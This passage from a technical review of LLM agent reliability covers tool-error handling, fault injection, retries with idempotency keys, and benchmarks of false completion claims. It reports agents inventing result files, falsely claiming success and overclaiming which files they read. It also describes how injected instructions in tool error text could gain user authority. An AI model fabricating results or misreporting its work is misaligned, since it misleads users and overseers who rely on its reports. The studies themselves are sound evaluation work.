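where P is the probability that the model writes exactly the call a next. If the record of the failure discourages a repeat, G is positive. It was negative for all six models. On simulated office tasks, with a choice of four possible calls, the average probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, o₀, that gave no hint of success or failure. This splits the effect into two parts:

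−G = [log P(a | C, a, o₀) − log P(a | C)] + [log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, o₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the context, and the second is the effect of learning that the call failed. The first accounted for 83% of the total on the office tasks. In a second test, on repairing short programs, real error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the pull towards copying it was far stronger.

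This explains the results of several possible remedies. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference, since it left the failed call in the context. Replacing the call with a short description written by the runtime, such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted", removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common when the models worked through whole tasks. Deletion returned the context to what it was before the mistake, and a model that always picks its most likely output will make the same mistake again from the same context.

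The jump from 0.06 to 0.54 probably overstates the change in ordinary use. Gumaan wrote the failing calls by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to produce them at the start. When an agent makes a mistake on its own, the failing call was presumably already likely. Results also differed widely between models. When each wrote its most likely next call, the three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed one exactly in 27% to 43% of cases, and the other three in 0% to 3%. Within each family, the effect was weaker in larger models. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan cautions against relying on it, because leaving out one model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

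### Where the error appears in the conversation

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, worked with larger models and varied where the error appears. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' tools returned three kinds of error, each with its own correct response. After a temporary failure, the model should repeat the call. After a fixable one, it should correct the call. After a permanent one, such as a denied permission, it should stop and tell the user. The runtime could add a sentence of guidance with this advice and a note that repeated the call, its arguments and the error text. These are the five forms of delivery:

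| Form | Failed call and error | What the runtime adds |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool's message |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance, usually at the end of the user's earlier message |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user message |

In the first study, six models faced 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. With C0, they responded correctly to about 41% of temporary and fixable errors, averaged over the models. C1 raised this to 78% and C2 to 99.9%. Since the guidance states the right response, these figures measure how well models follow advice rather than their ability to diagnose errors. The difference between C1 and C2 is more informative because both used the same guidance.

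With C0, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. These larger models often failed to repeat a call that would have worked, whereas Gumaan's tiny models too readily repeated calls that could not work. Whether a runtime should encourage or discourage repeats may therefore depend on the model.

Moving the error may also work partly by making models more likely to call tools in general. When Woo and colleagues tried the note without guidance, the models still handled about 97% of temporary and fixable errors correctly. But Qwen2.5-7B stopped after only 30% of permanent errors, compared with 100% under C0. Adding the guidance brought this back to 100%.

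### The Llama stopping failure

The guidance did not help Llama-3.1-8B. With C2 it never stopped after a permanent error, and in 55 of 60 cases it kept calling the same tool until it ran out of turns. It had rarely stopped with C0 either. But results for the larger Llama-3.3-70B show that the form of delivery can itself cause the problem, since that model stopped correctly in 95% of cases with C0, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller model, which called a tool again in all 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed exchange. Woo and colleagues don't claim to know why.

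The second study compared the forms on new scenarios with all 13 models. C3's rate of correct responses was 3.9 percentage points higher than C2's among the models of 3 to 35 billion parameters and 5.3 points higher among those of 27 to 70 billion. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, however, C3 was 0.1 to 0.2 points worse than C2.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in recorded sessions of a coding agent and tested one model from each size group. C3 beat C0 by 34.4 points with both models, but still produced a correct response in fewer than 60% of cases. It clearly beat C2 only with the model from the larger group, which responded correctly in 57.8% of cases with C3 and 45.6% with C2. Under stricter scoring, that difference shrank to 6.7 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence for telling the model what to do is therefore much stronger than the evidence for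 choosing C3 over C2, except with Llama models.

### Recovery on whole tasks

In the first two studies, the runtime had access to the type of error that had occurred. For the third, Woo and colleagues built C3 into an inference engine, the program that runs a model, and wrote rules that recognise errors by their flags and wording. They then tested the engine with this feature on and off, using two benchmarks with injected tool failures. ToolMaze scores whether an agent responds suitably to a failed tool, and Loud/Quiet scores whether the final state of a longer task is correct.

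| Benchmark, visible errors only | Models of 7–8 billion parameters | Models of 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze | +14.2 points | +10.5 points |
| Loud/Quiet | −1.1 points | +0.5 points |

The ToolMaze gains are large, though this comparison was not among the hypotheses Woo and colleagues fixed in advance. For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from temporary failures, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. After a permanent failure, ToolMaze passes an agent that stops, so part of its score rewards stopping, as the guidance recommends, even if the original task is not done. Loud/Quiet is stricter about this, and neither change on that benchmark is distinguishable from zero. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change the outcome of a long task.

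The rules also often failed to recognise the error. On ToolMaze they attached the right guidance to 29.8% of visible errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9% and none to the other 66.3%. All the wrong guidance was to repeat a call after a permanent failure. The rules add no guidance when an error's wording is ambiguous, which explains the low coverage but also reduces mistakes.

Woo and colleagues compared this with a client that was given the correct label for each injected fault. The client scored 16.8 points higher than the rules with the smaller models and 18.5 points higher with the larger ones, even though it put its guidance in the tool's own message (as in C1), the weaker position in the earlier studies. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the client and the engine differed in both the information they had and where they put the guidance. But it suggests that a correct label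 matters more than the best position in the conversation. The easiest place to produce that label is the tool itself, because its programmer can see whether the payment service returned "rate limit" or "permission denied". By the time the error reaches the engine, it may be just "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

A label from a server may be wrong, so Mehan recommends that the runtime check it against its own records and stop if it doesn't recognise the code. The check matters most for advice to repeat a call, which is reasonable for a read-only lookup but can issue a refund twice.

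A smaller test by Woo and colleagues suggests that the way errors are reported affects whether an agent fakes success. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. When the service refused access, any result file had to be invented. With C3 switched on, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. With C3 off, the agent running Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote an invented result in 33%, while with Qwen3-32B it did each in 50% of runs. The test had only six tasks, and the guidance explicitly told the model to stop and inform the user. Still, one sentence from the runtime appears to have prevented several fabricated results. When the service failed only temporarily, however, Qwen3-8B passed fewer runs with C3 than without it.

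### Tool text in a user message

C3 copies the tool's error text into a user-role message. Developers train models to give users' instructions more weight than text from tools, so someone who controls a tool's output could put an instruction in an error message and have the runtime deliver it with the user's authority. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but do not test it.

The danger of reporting errors in the user's turn depends on what the user is allowed to tell the agent to do. A shop's support agent shouldn't refund money just because a customer asks, so putting a courier's tracking error that ends with "refund this order in full" in the customer's turn adds little risk. A similar injected instruction could do much more damage with a personal assistant or a coding agent, whose user may be entitled to have it delete files or send emails.

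The runtime could reduce the risk by leaving the tool's text where it was and putting only its own wording in the new user message. C3 keeps the failed exchange, so the model could still read the details there, and the guidance sentences contain no text from the tool. Gumaan's short descriptions of failures also contain no text from the tool, because the runtime writes them from its own error categories. But in C2, C3 and C4 the note always included the error text, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would remain without it.

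## Fault-injection experiments on retries and duplicate actions

A clear, complete error message can still be wrong about what happened. If the refund tool reports a timeout after Stripe has created the refund, following advice to repeat the call may cost the shop another $40. Researchers study such cases by fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a failure at a chosen point in a system and record what the system does next. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in messages between agents, explains that many failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system. Some companies inject faults into their production systems, a practice called chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix's Simian Army tools.

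Researchers who inject a fault know the true outcome. For example, if they discard Stripe's reply to a successful refund request, they know that the refund exists and can count exactly how many duplicates the agent creates. But they also choose how often each fault occurs, so these experiments can show how agents respond to faults but can't be used to estimate how often agents will encounter them in practice.

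Faults can enter at any boundary in the runtime. *When Messages Go Wrong* describes AgentChaos, a tool that tests multi-agent systems by altering the model's responses at the provider interface. Such a test could, for example, cut off a refund request before the amount. The experiments below instead inject faults into tools or the services behind them, where an action can take effect without the agent knowing.

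### Four failures that mislead the agent

Mansoor and colleagues built simulated tools that fail in four ways. In each, the response or a later lookup can mislead the agent about the state of the world. The last three columns show how likely each failure was at the three fault levels they tested.

| Failure | What happens | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The action may take effect, but no reply arrives in time | 5% | 20% | 35% |
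| Delayed visibility | The action takes effect, but a lookup still shows the old state | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Partial success | Only some of the intended changes take effect | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| Stale conflict | The action fails because somebody changed the record after the agent read it | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Repeating the action isn't a reliable response to any of these faults. After a timeout or an empty lookup, the agent should check again, perhaps after a wait. After a partial success, it should do only the missing part. After a conflict, it should reread the record, because the refund may no longer be due.

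### Checking before retrying

The remedy that Mansoor and colleagues propose is a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and the tool. For a refund it would work like this:

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key and reads the response.
2. If the response reports success, the wrapper passes this on to the model. It does the same with a definite failure.
3. If the response is ambiguous, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits and then runs a verifier, a read-only test of the postcondition.
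4. If the verifier returns "true", the refund exists and the wrapper reports success. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper goes on to the next round and checks again.
5. When the rounds run out, the wrapper reports failure.

An "unknown" verdict helps only if the verifier can detect when its data may be out of date, so it needs the maximum lag as an input.

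One weakness of the printed algorithm is that it accepts any response that reports success, although the paper's own design principles call for checking the postcondition independently of the response. A tool that completed only part of its task but reported success would pass.

The algorithm also mishandles its last retry. The experiments allowed one retry, which in the printed version means one round. If the verifier returns "false", the wrapper resends the request, the round ends, and the wrapper reports failure without reading the new response, even though the refund may have gone through on that attempt. The program used in the experiments may differ from the printed version, but anyone who implements the printed version will reproduce this error.

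The third weakness is that the idempotency key changes with each new time interval. The wrapper keeps the same key within one call, but a model that receives a false report of failure may call the refund tool again. If it does so in a new interval, Stripe treats the request as a new refund. The verifier wouldn't prevent this, because the wrapper runs it only after an ambiguous response.

### Results from 300 runs

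Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with a baseline agent on two tasks. One was to activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total, all with the same small Gemini model. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference in duplicates at least as large as the one observed if both methods were equally prone to duplicates. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

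| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | p (duplicates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
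| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The paper's summary calls the reduction in duplicates "significant across all tested settings", but two of the six p-values are above 0.05. This matters less than it might seem because the wrapper produced fewer duplicates in all six settings, and 25 runs are too few for a precise estimate in any one of them.

A bigger problem is that the baseline agent was told to retry failed calls without checking the state of the world and to leave out idempotency keys. A capable model might check without being asked, so the experiment shows only that the wrapper is better than an agent told to retry blindly.

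The success rates also overstate performance, because the customer task's postcondition doesn't cover the welcome message. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent repeated an action in 20% of its customer runs, yet all 25 runs counted as successes.

A separate test, on the customer task at the medium fault level, removed parts of the wrapper to find out which ones mattered:

| Method | Success | Duplicates |
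|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that each retry risks a duplicate or a new fault. The success and duplicate rates add up to 100% in every row, so this test may have counted any run with a duplicate as a failure, which the main experiment clearly did not. If so, the success column adds no information to the duplicates column. An agent that never retries also leaves some work undone, which is safe for a shop only if somebody follows up on the failures it reports.

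### Requests that arrive late or twice

Verifying before a retry works when a lookup can show what happened. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* also tested faults for which it can't. Its sandbox, LIMBO, simulates six services, among them billing, email and software deployment. It keeps a ledger of every action that took effect, hidden from the agent, and a program counts duplicates from this ledger, so no LLM judge is involved. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs. These are the rates at which agents duplicated an action after each fault:

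| Fault | What the agent observes | What really happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Timeout | The action took effect | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | HTTP 500 | The action took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Late request | Timeout | The action took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| Double delivery | Success | The action took effect twice | 74% | 75% |

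After a lost reply, the frontier models nearly always looked up the result first. This check did not work for late requests, which had not yet taken effect when the models looked. Some agents waited at least a minute before repeating the action, but all 123 of them produced a duplicate because they had not waited long enough. Nearly all of these agents used lookups with a known lag and counted the lag from the moment of the error. If an email leaves 90 seconds after the request and the search of sent mail is 120 seconds behind, the email appears in the search 210 seconds after the request, so an agent that looks after 120 seconds will miss it.

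Delivering a request twice produces no error, so nothing prompts the agent to check for a duplicate action. The rates of duplicate actions are almost the same for every model because they depend on which tools accept an idempotency key, not on what the model does.

LIMBO treats a refund as safe to repeat, which makes sense if a refund returns the whole payment. But the shop allows partial refunds, and each accepted request issues another refund, much as each accepted request in LIMBO creates another email or support ticket.

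The study also tested a version of Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, without the automatic keys, on agents not told to retry blindly. The duplicate rate over all faults hardly changed for three frontier models: it was 20% without the wrapper and 22% with it for GPT-6 Sol, 23% with and without it for Claude Opus 5.5, and 26% without it and 27% with it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the rate fell from 40% to 35%. Much of the large gain in the original experiment therefore probably came from its baseline and its weaker model.

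These figures depend on a sentence at the end of every LIMBO task that asked for each action to happen exactly once. When the researchers removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late requests.

### Keys, waiting and asking a person

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* compared several ways to prevent the remaining duplicates. The most effective was changing the tools so that every write accepted an idempotency key. Agents then attached a key in 98% of runs with faults, without being told to. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9% after late requests and from 74% to 7% after double delivery.

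The duplicates that remained after late requests came from missing or changed keys. Agents repeated a request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. The runtime could prevent this by assigning one key to each intended action and overriding any key the model writes.

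If a tool doesn't support idempotency keys but its maximum delay is short and known, the runtime can wait that long before retrying. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave exactly-once success in 99% of runs, compared with 43% for waiting 60 seconds. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Supporting keys on every write and using a wrapper to attach them gave 94% in a minute and a half.

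Asking a person also worked well in the simulation. Frontier models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes that they could look up immediately and 31% of those with a delayed lookup, but only 13% of those with no lookup. When they had no lookup, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. The comparison is limited because all the writes without a lookup came from a single social media platform. The simulated operator could also see the true state of the service and always answered correctly, whereas a clerk at the shop would be searching the same Stripe records as the agent and might also have to wait.

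Two safeguards made results worse. Automatic retries made without the model's involvement, a common default in client software, lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. A more elaborate wrapper showed the model a message saying that it would verify every identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-request runs, down from 12%, and its duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper couldn't detect late requests either, so the message encouraged unsafe retries.

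### Wrong results in the right format

All these retries start from a visible timeout or error. A tool can also return a wrong value in the expected format, such as a payment of $900 instead of $90. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents detect faults of both kinds. The experiment consisted of 1,920 runs, using six models and 24 tasks in simulated services, including travel booking and a trading account. Each faulty run had one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted result. A corrupted result might have a number changed by 20% to 60% or an item missing from a list. A judge model, which wasn't told whether a run had a fault, used the agent's next message to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

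Agents treated 91.3% of explicit errors as problems, but only 58.8% of corrupted results. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of calls that had worked normally, so part of the 58.8% is probably false alarms. The judge agreed with a human reader in 85.9% of cases. An agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as having missed it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which injected faults into real files, a database and a local web server, also found that the type of fault, more than the model, largely determined whether an agent admitted the failure or invented an answer.

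Kraishan's results show why a fault experiment needs repeated runs without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task with the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run, and after a corrupted result, 60.4% did. Most of the mismatches after these two faults were therefore ordinary variation, which could have been mistaken for an effect of the faults without the fault-free comparison. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

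Corrupted results can still cause harm that the score doesn't measure. Kraishan altered only what the agent read, not the data in the service, and the score covers only the final state of the service. An agent that tells the customer to expect a $400 refund could match the fault-free run if the actual refund was $40.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze, the benchmark that Woo and colleagues also used. It runs 400 tasks with both temporary and permanent faults. Recovery means retrying after a temporary fault, and finding another route after a permanent one or stopping if there is none. Averaged over nine models that had been warned about tool failures, the recovery rates were roughly:

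| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible wrong result | 28% | 18% |

ToolMaze isn't a suitable test of whether retries are safe. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* points out that benchmarks of this kind don't track whether a write that appeared to fail actually took effect, so they don't penalize an agent for sending the same email twice.

A warning helped in ToolMaze but not in Kraishan's experiment. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, that the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of corrupted results with this instruction and 60.6% without it. In ToolMaze, a warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with a temporary wrong result from 6.75% to 43.25%. The ToolMaze warning was more specific, describing possible tool failures and ways to recover from them. Some of ToolMaze's wrong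 results may also be easier to spot, such as a negative number of items in stock. A team could reasonably try a detailed warning, but should test it on errors like those in its own system.

Larger models recover only slightly better. Among six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.85 percentage points in success without faults but only 4.88 points in recovery. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) injected faults between runtimes and MCP servers, and average scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Their model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than one with 20 billion. These comparisons cover only six and two models, however, and in LIMBO stronger models did much better after lost replies. Capability seems to help most when a lookup can show what happened.

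A later paper, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), also found a fault in ToolMaze itself. When a model requested several tools in one reply, the benchmark's runtime executed only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so models treated the skipped calls as if they had run. The study corrected this fault before using the benchmark. The runtime may therefore have caused some of the failures in the original results, though it isn't clear how many.

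### Adding alternatives to a suspicious result

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses an ordinary program to detect wrong results. The program learns rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive or that one date never precedes another. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and adds a notice, which the agent can ignore, that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use.

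On ToolMaze tasks with plausible wrong results, the notices raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Removing the list of tools from the notice eliminated the gain, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. Adding detail about the broken rule made no detectable difference. In Ray and Goyal's text-adventure experiment, nearly all the benefit of better error messages also came from a list of valid commands.

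The method helps less when agents can finish the task without it. On a set of AppWorld tasks, 25 of 32 runs succeeded with the notices and 25 of 32 without them. On ToolMaze tasks with no fault, false alarms accompanied five extra successes and five extra failures.

The hardest test used fault types from Wu's incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the program's rules. The program detected about 46% of these faults. It caught 25 of 30 that involved structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in ordinary text. This limit is serious because error text of that kind led to the invented platform crisis in Wu's study. A program that examines only responses also can't detect when a normal-looking refund ID doesn't correspond to an actual refund.

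### Resuming interrupted work and undoing mistakes

If the runtime crashes halfway through a task, durable execution lets it continue without starting over. The runtime saves the result of each step to permanent storage before moving on. After a crash, it goes through the steps from the beginning but uses the saved results instead of repeating completed actions. For an agent, it must also save the model's responses, because the model may choose different steps if it runs again, and the saved results would no longer match them.

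A durable execution runtime can still send a refund request twice. If it crashes after Stripe has created the refund but before saving the result, the log shows an unfinished step and the restarted runtime repeats the request. Durable execution therefore needs idempotency keys, and the runtime must save each key before it sends the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* describes a related design, AgentRewind, which can return an agent's conversation and files to an earlier point. It treats calls to outside services as irreversible and replays their results from its log.

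The usual remedy for an action that has gone wrong is a compensating action, a new action that offsets it. Suppose the shop's agent marks the lamp as returned, orders a replacement and then finds that the manufacturer has stopped making it. The agent could cancel the order and remove the mark. Engineers use the term saga for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. Systems such as SagaLLM, Atomix and Cordon bring compensation or database-style transactions to agents. The LIMBO study lists these systems but does not test them.

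LIMBO's results suggest two limits on compensation. Some effects, such as a sent email, can't be reversed, and the benchmark counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Compensation also can't begin until somebody knows it is needed. Among 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate, the agent's final report listed the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

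### When the record and the world disagree

Undoing an agent's action leaves its memory of the action intact, and editing its history doesn't change the world. Pakhomov and colleagues, whose experiment on stored wrong values showed that a cleaned history can hurt, varied both the world and the history in another experiment on AppWorld. They stopped an agent just after it had written to a database, then set the database to its state before or after the write. Independently, they set the tool's response to report success or failure. Another model then continued the task. The table shows how often it completed the whole task, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

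| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The write is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The write is not in the database | 28% | 45% |

A report of success helped the models when it was true and harmed them considerably when it was false. They could have queried the database, but evidently they often relied on the history instead. In six of the eight models, the effect of the report clearly depended on the state of the database. The success and failure reports also differed in more than their truth, since the failure report explicitly stated that no data had changed and some success reports included a useful identifier.

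The bottom-left cell describes what happens if the shop restores its order database from last night's backup while an agent is partway through a job. The agent's history still shows the lamp as returned, though the database no longer does. A durable-execution log would also wrongly list the return as done, so the runtime would skip that step. After a restore, the operators need to compare the log with the database and add a note about every action that the restore undid.

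## Measurements of false completion claims

The LIMBO agents usually reported a task as completed even when they had duplicated an action, but they did so only after the researchers had planted faults. Other studies include runs with unaltered tools. Comparing an agent's claim with the environment's state reveals false success, and comparing it with the agent's transcript reveals overclaiming.

A support agent that writes "I checked your order history and refunded $40" without opening the order history has overclaimed, even if the refund is correct. If the refund tool returns a false confirmation and the agent passes it on, the agent has not overclaimed, but the customer still receives a false report of success.

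### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 recorded runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. Agents built on eight models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark checks whether the final state of the environment is the one the task required, and 1,730 runs failed this test. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message:

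| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

There were 616 false successes, about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that writes out long reasoning before it acts. In its false successes, Qwen3 tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. These transcripts show that reasoning alone doesn't prevent false claims, though transcripts from one model can't establish that reasoning causes them.

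The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can also act and can check whether the problem has gone away. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. If a telecom agent announces a repair too early, the customer may reply that the phone still doesn't work. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because τ²-bench has only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and that domain differs from the other two in other ways.

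*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports supporting evidence from τ²-bench's telecom tasks, run without a customer so that the agent alone decides when to stop. GPT-4.1 declared itself done and scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. In one run, a model stopped at a measured connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. A zero score doesn't prove that the agent made a false claim, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with Advani's 3%.

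### How reliable the labels are

Advani labels closing messages by matching them against two lists of phrases. A message with a phrase such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set" counts as a claim of success. One with "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" or "shall I proceed" counts as an honest failure. A message that matches both lists or neither counts as ambiguous.

The method is crude and would count "Your request has been denied" as a claim of success because it contains "has been". To check the labels, a person classified 200 of the failed runs before seeing how the phrase lists had labelled them. The person's labels matched the lists' labels on 183 runs, including 92 of the 100 that the lists had labelled false successes. The sample left out the ambiguous runs, where disagreement would have been most likely.

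Advani also trained simple text classifiers to distinguish false successes from true ones. They worked nearly as well without the closing message, which Advani takes as evidence that the labels capture more than a few stock phrases. But the classifiers may have learned to recognise failure in general, since only the false successes are failed runs. The check by a human reader is better evidence for the labels.

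Two other problems could inflate the figures. The phrase lists don't identify which action a message refers to. If an agent issues the right refund but forgets the customer's second request, the run fails, and the true statement "your refund has been processed" counts as a false success. The benchmark may also grade some successful runs as failures. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the airline tasks in the original τ-Bench, and if τ²-bench inherited any of them, some agents were right to claim success. The safest reading of the 45% is that nearly half of the runs graded as failures ended with a confident message.

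### How much a claim should change the reader's mind

Even an agent that sometimes makes false claims provides some information when it reports success. The amount depends on how much more often it makes the claim after a success than after a failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds of success after a claim = odds of success before × P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure)

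The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. P(claim | failure) is the share of failed runs that end in a claim of success, which is 0.45 for the airline. Advani did not label the closing messages of successful runs, so P(claim | success) must be assumed. It is at most 1, which would mean that the agent claims success after every successful run, and this value gives the claim the most weight it could have.

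The airline runs included 1,404 successes and 393 failures, so the odds of success before reading the message were 3.57 to 1, or 78%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Multiplying the two gives odds of 7.9 to 1, or 89%. The same calculation for each domain gives:

| Domain | Chance of success before the claim | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 2.2 | 89% |
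| Retail | 78% | 2.1 | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 33 | over 99% |

An airline claim of success therefore halves the risk of failure, from 22% to 11%. A telecom claim nearly eliminates the risk, but the ratio between the telecom failure rates is sensitive to rounding and to how ambiguous messages are classified. It was calculated from the rounded figure of 3%, and falls to about 29 with the actual count of 15 in 442. If all the ambiguous telecom messages were claims of success, it would be below 5. The same reclassification would lower the airline ratio only to 1.6.

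The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how often the agent fails, so it also applies to a more reliable agent that behaves the same way when it fails. Suppose the shop's agent gets 90% of refunds right and has the airline's ratio of 2.2. A claim then raises the chance of success from 90% to about 95%, and roughly one in 21 claimed refunds is still missing or wrong. The shop can't multiply by 2.2 again by asking the agent whether it is sure, because the second answer relies on the same transcript as the first.

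If an agent claims success after every failure as well as every success, the probability of the claim is 1 in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is then also 1, and the claim doesn't change the odds that the task succeeded. One developer ran two models on four small browser tasks, and the agent didn't admit failure at the end of any of the 160 runs. But when the developer cut off the login session halfway through a task, one of the models admitted failure in 18 of 20 runs. A ratio measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

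### Status fields in AppWorld

Advani also analysed AppWorld runs, in which the agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field, so no phrase list is needed to identify its claim. This status field was useless for two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they wrote anything, whether or not the task had worked. The data come from models of 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

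Advani excluded those two designs. In the other two, 1,879 failed runs ended with a status, and 1,425 of them (75.8%) had the status "success". This headline figure also excludes 1,042 runs that ended without a status. If all of those runs failed, the share of failures with a false claim drops to 49%.

All 454 "fail" statuses came from runs that had failed, so every successful run with a status claimed success and P(claim | success) is 1. P(claim | failure) is 0.758, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Among runs with a status, 24% succeeded overall, compared with 29% of those that claimed success, so an AppWorld agent that reported success had probably failed.

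### Claims to have read everything

False success can occur only when a task fails. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which instead tests whether agents describe their own work accurately. It gives an agent a folder of files and asks it to review them, write a one-page brief and report how it scoped the review. The five scenarios are a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on a software release, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next work period. Each has between 100 and 519 files that count towards the score. The tools work, and all the files fit within every proprietary model's context limit.

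A program searches the transcript for lines that occur in only one file. If even one such line reached the agent or one of its subagents, which are helper agents it can start, that file counts as touched. A judge model then compares the agent's final message and brief with the list of untouched files. An incomplete run falls into one of three categories:

- In an admission, the agent discloses that it didn't cover everything.
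- In an omission, it leaves the gap unmentioned.
- In an explicit overclaim, it says that it read files in full when at least one of them was untouched.

Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of these runs. Smyth and colleagues classed 80.4% of the incomplete runs as misleading, a category that includes both omissions and explicit overclaims.

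| Model | Incomplete runs | Misleading, among incomplete | Explicit overclaim, among incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 96% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 76% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% | 55% |
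| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 52% |
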